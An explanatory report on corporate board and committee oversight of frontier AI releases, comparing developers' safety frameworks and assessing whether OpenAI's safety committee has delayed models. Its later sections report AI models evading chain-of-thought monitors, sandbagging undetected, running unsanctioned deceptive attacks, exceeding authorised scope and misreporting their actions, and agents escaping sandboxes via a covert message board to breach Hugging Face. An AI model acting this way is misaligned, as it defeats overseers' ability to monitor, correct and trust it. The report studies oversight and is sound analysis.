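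The decision also surprised people who had read the company's plans closely. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down together and would not do so alone. About a month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. The executives may have changed their minds, or their lawyers may have described the plans cautiously for investors. Either way, outsiders couldn't have predicted the delay from Anthropic's documents, and they would have just as much trouble predicting when it will end.

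Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay but thought it didn't go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both claims could be right, because a delay can take away a good part of one company's lead while barely slowing the industry. The estimate also leaves out that the model could be better aligned and harder to steal, which may be the main benefit of the delay.

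The episode is good evidence that managers can hold back even when nobody above them has a veto. They may even be better placed than a committee to do so early. No incident had occurred, and a committee that waits for a finished model and its test results would have had nothing to review in November. The founders' voting power probably also helped, since investors who had bought shares less than two weeks before the announcement could not have outvoted them.

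But Amodei and his colleagues, who imposed the delay, can also end it. In January they could start training even if Anthropic's security is still below the standard he described. The trust would have no direct way to stop them unless they justified the decision largely by pointing to their competitors.

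## What board-level oversight exists at Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and other developers?

At most other developers, the published safety rules leave release decisions to executives and give no board committee the right to block a model's release. The founders of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX (xAI's owner) also hold enough votes to choose the directors, which limits what any committee could do against their wishes.

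### What companies have put in writing

The 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of these written rules. It covers the twelve developers that kept a promise made at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers, all at SaferAI at the time, graded each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent for a criterion it did not address, 25 percent for one it partly addressed, and 100 percent for one it met to the highest standard. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

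Overall scores were low, from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, partly because the criteria describe what much older industries do. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance. The median developer scored 20 percent there, but a company that matched its best competitor on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because developers haven't adopted known practices. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy.

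Only OpenAI and Naver scored well for having a board risk committee, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over releases.

Committees of managers were even rarer. The only company with a formal one was G42, from the United Arab Emirates. G42 calls it the Frontier AI Governance Board, but its members are four employees: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the researchers disclose.)

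The study grades companies on their promises, which they can break. xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The scores can also be too harsh, since a company would have received no credit for a board committee whose charter was published elsewhere. And because the criteria cover whether a process exists but not its quality, a company could get full marks for a committee whose members understood little about AI.

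A newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is meant to take companies' conduct into account. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a survey of the companies and public evidence up to June 3, 2026. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so their grades are based on less information.

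For governance and accountability, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai failed. Each grade combines four indicators, so a company could do badly for reasons largely unrelated to its board.

The two ratings are hard to combine. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on governance, but the index ranks Google DeepMind higher. The index also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Naver. OpenAI got 90 percent for its board committee in the study but a C for governance in the index. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. Their recommendation seems sensible even with a strong board committee, since part-time directors are unlikely to catch every case in which executives reject their own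 experts' advice.

### Google's councils and Alphabet's risk committee

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and Alphabet owns it through Google. Oversight could therefore come from inside the laboratory or from Alphabet's board.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal staff councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director Helen King, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of very advanced AI and recommends safety measures. The version of Google DeepMind's safety framework that Stelling and colleagues graded referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". More than a year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently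 of the executives.

In March 2019 Google also announced an outside advisory body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members would discuss the ethics of AI and other technologies. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council after little more than a week. The council would only have given advice, so dissolving it did not change executives' control over releases.

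Alphabet (2024) told its stockholders that its board received reports on AI from senior managers and the Audit and Compliance Committee. In October 2025 the board split off a risk committee. Its charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, covers the company's main "legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" but does not mention AI or model releases. A dangerous model would presumably count as an operational risk, and probably also as a legal, policy and reputational one.

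The committee can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. OpenAI has published nothing as specific about its own committee's investigative powers. But Alphabet's committee has no stated power to approve, delay or halt anything. On paper, it can make recommendations to the board, which can remove the committee's members at any time.

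Its three members are Roger Ferguson, the chair, who is chief investment officer at Red Cell Partners; Marty Chávez, a partner at the investment firm Sixth Street; and Robin Washington, president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. All three meet Nasdaq's tests for independence. They are also the only members of the audit committee, which also oversees risk, according to Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*. In 2025 the audit committee met thirteen times and the new committee once, though the new one existed for only the last ten weeks of the year and its charter requires at least four meetings annually. With that much audit work, the directors may have little time for a detailed report on how a bioterrorist could use Gemini.

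Alphabet shareholders submitted a proposal on the board's oversight of AI in 2026. The directors recommended a vote against it in the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). They argued that the whole board is responsible for the risks of AI, that the existing committees already report to it, and that the board's "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" makes further rules unnecessary.

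Alphabet's board does have technical depth. The chairman, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, Frances Arnold is a professor of biochemistry and chemical engineering, and Google's two founders are also directors. Few boards could better follow an argument about a model's abilities. But Hennessy and Arnold sit on the nominating committee, not the risk committee. And when a whole board is responsible for a subject, along with strategy, acquisitions and everything else, each director can easily assume that someone else has read the safety report. Under its charter, the risk committee isn't responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly, so it could reasonably leave AI to the full board.

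### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all explain fairly clearly how they decide whether to release a model, and Stelling and colleagues gave each of them 75 percent on that criterion. However, the explanations describe a role only for management, not for the board.

Microsoft's framework makes designated senior executives responsible for managing risks. Of the twelve developers in the study, only Microsoft said explicitly who is responsible for them. It also has a chief responsible AI officer, whose duties the framework does not clearly define. The framework is subject to Microsoft's independent internal audit. Microsoft scored 50 percent for internal audit, the highest in the study. It isn't clear whether the auditors examine the risks themselves or only check that staff have followed the procedure, but either would be more than OpenAI's framework offers its committee.

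At Amazon, the people who test a model must report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The senior vice president is the executive with the most to lose from a delay. The security chief and the lawyers could object, but they would be objecting as colleagues, and the framework contains little or nothing about informing the directors of a disagreement.

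Meta assigns the decision to a designated group of leaders. It clearly commits to stopping development of a model if it can't reduce the risk, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it has described. If a competitor's model could already help someone cause the same catastrophe, the commitment doesn't seem to apply. Meta's executives can apparently make this comparison with competitors' models themselves, while Anthropic's rules require its board and trust to approve a release that depends heavily on this kind of comparison.

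Meta's directors may also have trouble hearing about problems from employees. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Seeing a colleague treated this way might well deter an employee from writing to the board.

None of this proves that the three boards neglect AI, since an audit committee could question managers about it every quarter without any mention in a safety framework. One of these boards is less likely to have an undisclosed veto over releases, because disclosing it would have brought good publicity and raised the company's scores.

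### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI, which makes the Grok models, no longer has a separate corporate parent of its own. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it on February 2, 2026, and sold shares to the public in June. The business now goes by the name SpaceXAI. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reports that Musk intends to change the name again, because President Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence", but has set no date.

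SpaceX's board therefore oversees Grok as well as rockets and satellites. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, provides for two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and director nominations. Neither committee's listed duties include AI safety. The board may create more committees and has general responsibility for overseeing risk, but the filing leaves it mainly to executives to assess and manage risks. After the listing, SpaceX added the venture capitalist Roelof Botha to its board and audit committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026).

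xAI's directors seem to have little internal safety work to rely on. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Even a board committee with a full veto would struggle without anyone to prepare the reports it needed.

xAI's written promises also became weaker during 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August versions of its framework and found that "would" had become "may" in several places. In February the company committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August the outside testing had gone, and xAI wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities.

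xAI's framework has one strength, a promise to protect employees who report breaches, including those who go to government agencies about an imminent threat to public safety. An xAI engineer with concerns might do better to start with an agency than with the board.

### Naver

Naver gives its directors more authority over AI than almost any other developer does. Under its framework, the board or its risk management committee makes "the final decisions", whereas OpenAI's framework lets executives decide first and the board step in afterwards. Naver also promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold.

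Naver's directors make the final decision, but Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 10 percent for its arrangements for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. It scored zero on security measures to prevent model theft, and 10 percent overall. A risk working group and the Future AI Center are meant to support the process, but Naver gives little detail on how, and it doesn't describe how directors learn about what they are deciding. They may be well briefed in practice. If they aren't, they will probably approve whatever management proposes.

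### Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Three of the main Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published no safety framework or governance structure when the Future of Life Institute assessed them. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, a commitment that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team, and the reviewers thought the company was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Z.ai has some procedures for responding to incidents and for limiting the dangers of models it uses internally. Outsiders can't tell who at either company could stop a release, or whether directors have any part in that decision.

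The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings reflected China's regulations more than the companies' own choices. They criticised Z.ai and Alibaba for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". Binding regulation has some advantages over self-supervision, which is mostly what American developers have had. But a regulator can only act on dangers it knows about, and a company may miss dangers if nobody there is responsible for looking for them.

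### What founder control does to a committee

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have issued shares with ten votes each, mostly held by founders, alongside ordinary shares with one vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have long held just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority at Meta. Musk was due to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes at SpaceX after its listing.

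A founder in this position can vote for different directors at the next annual meeting, and the directors know it, so he doesn't need to overrule a safety committee. Other stockholders also can't force a board to create a committee that the founder doesn't want. For example, Alphabet's other stockholders could not have passed the 2026 proposal on AI oversight against the combined votes of Page and Brin.

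SpaceX is the most extreme case. Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and his class of shares alone elects a majority of the board. Only a vote of that class can remove him, so he can't be fired without his own vote, according to a letter from pension fund officials quoted by Fortune (2026). CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected that these rights have no expiry date. The heads of three large public pension systems also complained in their *Letter to SpaceX* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost) that stockholders need so large a stake to sue directors on the company's behalf that such lawsuits are hardly a real option.

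Nasdaq also lets a company with a controlling stockholder do without a majority of independent directors. SpaceX said it would use exemptions of this kind, although it classed five of its first eight directors as independent. Their formal independence may mean little, because Musk has enough votes to remove any of the five.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer run Alphabet, and they can outvote the other stockholders only if they vote together. A safety committee there might be able to resist the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if the founders stayed neutral or took its side. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive is also the controlling stockholder, so a committee that wanted to delay a launch would be opposing the person who decides whether its members keep their seats.

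Founder control also has advantages for safety. Alphabet's directors defend it as a source of stability and "strategic flexibility", and a founder who wants to delay a model can ignore investors who complain, as Anthropic's founders could in November 2026. A committee might be very effective under such a founder, as long as he welcomed its advice. But nobody outside can make him listen if he no longer wants to. OpenAI's committee has some protection against this, because a nonprofit controls the company and has made promises to two attorneys general.

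Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so their boards could set up a committee with a veto and keep it as long as most directors supported it. Founder control therefore can't explain why their frameworks don't mention such a committee.

### The arrangements compared

For each developer, the table lists the highest body known to have a role in safety decisions. It also includes Google DeepMind's councils because their role differs so much from that of Alphabet's board.

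| Developer | Body | Level | Members | Power over a release | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Five directors | Can withhold approval or order a halt | System cards, but not the committee's votes or reasons |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, alongside the board | Outside trust | Four trustees and a vacancy (October 2026) | Must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors; otherwise hears afterwards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
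| Alphabet (Google) | Risk and Compliance Committee | Company board | Ferguson, Chávez, Washington | None stated | Charter, members, number of meetings |
| Google DeepMind | Two internal councils | Staff | Led by Ibrahim and King, and by Legg | Review and advice; power to halt unclear | Safety framework |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Management | Framework gives no names | Executives decide | Promises test results and a risk rating for each model |
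| Meta | A leadership group | Management | Framework gives no names | Executives decide | Promises model documentation |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Management | Head of model development, chief security officer and lawyers receive the reports | Executives decide | Promises model documentation |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | Parent company's board | Eight directors at the listing, then Botha | General authority only; Musk controls the votes | Promised test results, but Grok 4 had no model card at release |
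| Naver | Board or its risk management committee | Company board | Framework gives no names | Makes the final decision | Description of its governance |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No safety framework as of June 2026 |

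## Has a safety committee stopped or delayed a model release?

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed model releases, but outsiders don't know which ones. The main evidence is sworn testimony about these delays that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026. No public account describes the committee refusing a release outright. Hardly any other developer has a committee that can block a release, so there are few cases to compare. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but its management appears to have made that decision.

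### Two formal requests

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

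Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a company statement because he was under oath and Musk's lawyers could question him. But he was describing his own committee, in a trial where OpenAI benefited from looking careful, and the published parts of his testimony contain few checkable details. Six months earlier, in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might still not know about the two requests.

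Kolter spoke of requests, although the committee formally has the power to give orders. The difference may matter little, since directors usually ask before they order, and a request that management accepts at once has the same effect as an order. But it is unclear what would happen if the chief executive refused.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's executives may accept the committee's authority, as the attorneys general intended, or the committee may have asked only for delays that barely affected the company, for instance when engineers were already behind schedule. The explanation may differ from model to model.

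The informal delays may have mattered more than the formal ones. If the company needs the committee's approval, members can hold up a launch by declining to finish their review until they get the data they want. They can do this without accusing anyone of being unsafe, and executives can shorten the delay by providing the data. Some of these delays probably made models safer and others may have been little more than slow paperwork, but Kolter's quoted remarks don't distinguish between the two.

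Nobody has disclosed which models the two formal requests concerned, when the committee made them, how long the delays lasted, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The dates matter because if both requests came before October 2025, the committee was using powers that OpenAI had given it voluntarily, and the requests can't be attributed to the agreements with California and Delaware.

One public delay from that period came in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, a model that anyone can download and run, to test it further and review high-risk areas. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) classifies the episode as a hazard, meaning the system could plausibly have led to harm but had not done so. One of Kolter's two requests could plausibly have concerned this model, because a company can't take back a model that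 people have already downloaded. But no public evidence connects the committee to the delay, and OpenAI's managers could easily have wanted more tests themselves.

Releases can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to the committee. In June 2026, a month after Kolter testified, OpenAI held back its next models at the Trump administration's request. The article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company's objection that such a process keeps the best tools from users and "cyber defenders", among others. OpenAI complied, but hoped for a broader release within weeks. Missed launch dates alone are therefore not enough to identify delays caused by the committee.

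### How many models could the committee have delayed?

The significance of two formal delays would depend on how many models the company had released. OpenAI made at least eleven major releases between September 2024, when it remade the committee, and February 2026.

| Period | Major releases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2024 | o1-preview, o1 | 2 |
| January to June 2025 | o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 with o4-mini | 4 |
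| July to December 2025 | gpt-oss (the open-weight model), GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 4 |
| January to February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 |
| Total | | 11 |

The table counts models that launched together as one release. It leaves out image and video generators, products built on existing models, routine updates, and coding or premium versions of models already listed. Any major releases in the three months before Kolter testified would raise the total.

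If the two formal requests concerned different models in the table, the committee formally delayed about 18 percent of major releases. The true share could well be lower, because both requests might have concerned the same model, or one might have concerned a video generator or a model that OpenAI never released.

The "many other times" are harder to fit into this count. With only eleven or so major releases, many informal delays would mean that the committee affected the timing of a large share of them or held up some models repeatedly. It may also review smaller releases that the table omits. In any of these cases, the committee would be more active than the figure of two suggests, though it may not have changed what the company releases.

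### o1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's published example of the committee's work is its September 2024 review of o1, but the company did not describe any question the committee asked or condition it set.

The example is weaker still because the preview of o1 came out days before the committee gained the power to delay launches. When it reviewed the preview, the committee could probably only recommend a delay to the full board. Directors did see test results before a launch, which had some value, but the review doesn't show how they would use the power to delay one.

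The following April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time. Users noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that its automated tests and a trial with some users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the update.

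An outside check might have helped here, since managers had to weigh a vague warning from experts against encouraging numbers. But the committee may never have heard about the update. OpenAI had promised to brief it on major releases, and a change to an existing model's personality would hardly have seemed major beforehand. OpenAI did not credit the committee with withdrawing the update, so the episode is better evidence about which decisions reach the committee than about how it decides.

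In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing the model without safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, which the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Not For Private Gain mentions the allegation as one reason to question whether OpenAI follows its framework, but doesn't try to determine whether it is true.

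OpenAI's reading may have been right, but the company was interpreting its own ambiguous rule in a way that let it launch. An independent committee should be well placed to check such a decision. OpenAI defended its reading by citing the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint. If the committee also reviewed the question, it either accepted the company's reading or obtained changes that outsiders can't see. The model could have been one of the two that the committee formally delayed.

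### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a harder test because OpenAI rated it more dangerous than anything it had released before. In August 2026, the company warned that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. OpenAI also paused some training that month.

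The delay was short. OpenAI released the model on September 3, two days after it confirmed the Critical rating.

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, but OpenAI had not yet written down which safeguards such a model needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards it chose for Astra. The company made the model harder to trick into giving harmful help, trained it to be more cautious with users it had flagged as potentially high-risk, and began monitoring every outside use in which the model operates other software. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. When a monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review it. For developers who connect to the model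 directly, the task stops.

OpenAI had evidence that Astra was also better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at staying within the limits of its instructions.

The first argument against the release is that those results may not be reliable. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told the model to perform badly on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI warned in its system card, quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was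 already sabotaging safety-related tasks it didn't like.

OpenAI responds that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that its broader tests show a model that breaks fewer rules. This response is reasonable but incomplete. If a model can hide what it is doing during a test, good test results are weaker evidence of good behavior, including those that made Astra look well behaved.

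Later evidence made the decision look somewhat worse. In late September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks, in which Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in the real world. Robert Kirk, who leads this kind of alignment testing at the institute, still found the behaviour concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

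OpenAI's overview doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. But the committee has an approval right over safety decisions, and releasing Astra, the first Critical model, was clearly one. The committee therefore most likely reviewed Astra and allowed the release, perhaps after asking for some of the safeguards on OpenAI's list.

If so, it did so without Paul Christiano, who joined six days after the launch. Kolter was then the only member whose main work was in machine learning. He would have had to judge whether OpenAI could trust its own tests, a difficult technical question, with little help from the other three. The committee may have concluded that the safeguards were good enough, or that defenders needed the model quickly to find flaws before attackers did. OpenAI's overview explains the company's reasons, which may have differed from the committee's.

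### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. On September 28, after a Wall Street Journal report, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

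Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are more dangerous together than alone, because people will find it hard to notice and correct the problem if a model exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of its actions.

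These faults may be connected to the model's appeal. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) describing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but not very useful. If it never gives up, though, it may treat a security control as another obstacle and try to get around it.

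The cancellation hurt OpenAI, because it became public the day before the company's annual developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also thinks it unlikely that OpenAI was only seeking publicity, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

Still, OpenAI gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than the word "cancelled" suggests. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. It also kept the underlying base model and planned to build later versions on it, so the decision was closer to requiring more work on the model than to abandoning years of research.

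It isn't clear who made the decision to cancel. OpenAI announced it and Jain explained it, but published accounts don't describe any role for the committee. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI acted without a government telling it to. The executives could have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group not to release the model, and the committee might only have heard about it afterwards. Or the committee could have warned weeks earlier that it would not approve a model that did worse than Astra on these tests.

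There is no evidence that Christiano was responsible, although he had joined the committee 19 days before the announcement and had publicly supported slowing down where necessary. OpenAI would presumably have run the tests whether or not he had joined.

Managers can also hold back a model without a committee. Kobie notes that OpenAI declined to release an early GPT model in 2019, five years before the committee existed, because it considered the model too dangerous. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to approved organisations, although its release process does not normally require a committee's consent. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes drop a launch for safety reasons, but very weak evidence that its committee can force it to.

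Jackson praises the decision but objects to OpenAI making it. He argues that governments should assess whether such models are safe enough, because every company has strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market and a careful company's competitors may not hold back. A board committee addresses only part of this objection, because it can give the decision to people with less to gain from a launch but has no authority over competitors.

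### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The company said the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But on two tests, it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. According to system card findings quoted by Mowshowitz, the model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

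OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not report its actions accurately, then released a successor that was in one respect worse at reporting than GPT-6 Astra. This may be defensible, because failing to mention a missing file is less serious than hiding an unauthorised action, and the withheld and released models may have had very different scores. But OpenAI has not explained exactly what standard it applied in September, so outsiders can't check whether it applied the same one in November.

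A committee could have checked this by asking for both models' results side by side. There is no public report that it did so or reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in any other way, though its approval right should have applied to this release too. If it did review the model, Christiano could have taken part.

### What a small number of vetoes means

A committee that never blocks a release may be deferring to management, since it is awkward to delay a launch that hundreds of people have worked towards. But a good committee could also block few releases. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, Lopatto and Field reported, and those staff should find most problems long before five part-time directors do. Staff may also fix weak safeguards before the committee asks about them, and some models may not be dangerous enough to justify a veto.

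A record without refusals does little to distinguish a diligent committee from one that approves everything. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a diligent committee would find good reason to refuse one major release in ten, and that each release is independent of the others. The probability that it would refuse none of eleven is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31 percent. A committee that approves everything is certain to refuse none, so it is only about three times as likely to produce this record.

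Suppose instead that staff fix most problems in advance, so that only one release in fifty still deserves a refusal when it reaches the committee. The diligent committee would then refuse none of the eleven about 80 percent of the time, making it hard to distinguish from a committee that approves everything. The one-in-ten and one-in-fifty rates are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With so few releases, counting refusals can't show much about a committee unless it refuses models often.

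Kolter's two formal requests show that the committee has asked for things, but it may ask only when it expects management to agree.

OpenAI must already have records that would provide more evidence. For the two delays, the most useful would be the launch date planned before the committee's request, the actual launch date, and a list of what changed in between. The committee made a difference if executives had already declared the model ready and the delay led to a stronger safeguard.

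Dated drafts of the safety reports could show whether staff fix problems because of the committee. Suppose a team tightened a model's filters a week before sending its report to the directors, and internal messages show that the team was worried about Kolter's questions. That would be good evidence of influence that would not appear in a list of vetoes. The evidence would be weaker if the team had routinely made such changes before the committee existed.

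If the committee defers to executives, its minutes would show signs of it. The most informative cases would be those in which the Safety Advisory Group recommended more safeguards, the executives disagreed, and the committee had to choose. A few of these would reveal more than dozens of uncontroversial launches. A committee that always sided with the executives, or approved long reports a few hours after receiving them, would look much more deferential than one that sometimes sent reports back.

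Showing that few models deserved a veto is harder, because it depends partly on what happened after release. If an approved model later caused serious trouble, investigators could check whether the committee's papers contained a warning. A fault that nobody had found shouldn't count against the directors as much as one described in a report they had approved.

Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee required safeguards or delayed releases, and suggests that the company do so in its annual public report. Once a model is on sale, disclosing when, why and for how long it was delayed would rarely help an attacker. Publishing the minutes would be riskier because directors might speak less freely, but the attorneys general could examine the minutes in private.

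## What did OpenAI's committee do about the agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that did most of the damage used an internal research model. OpenAI never meant to release that model, so the committee's best-known power, which is over releases, did not apply. OpenAI briefed the committee after the breach, but there is no public evidence that anyone warned it beforehand.

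### Early signs in May and June

In May, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many had no internet access. On May 12, the day Zico Kolter testified about the committee's delays, one agent left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission.

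An internal team noticed both problems in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI hasn't explained what the team did next, and it is unclear whether the news reached senior management, let alone the committee.

If the committee had known, it could have used its authority over model development to demand a report from the company's leaders and probably to order closer monitoring. But staff had missed the significance of the warning, so they were unlikely to include it in a briefing for directors.

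On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. On-call staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using a message board. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, these staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI left this decision out of both the report's table of key events and the timeline in its public summary. The table covers technical events, so the omission may be innocent, but a director who read only the summary would not have learned about the decision.

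June 27 was a Saturday, and nobody would expect on-call staff to phone four part-time directors about one alert. The committee could have helped earlier by requiring clear rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. OpenAI started writing clearer rules after the breach.

### The restart of July 7

On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it fail. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

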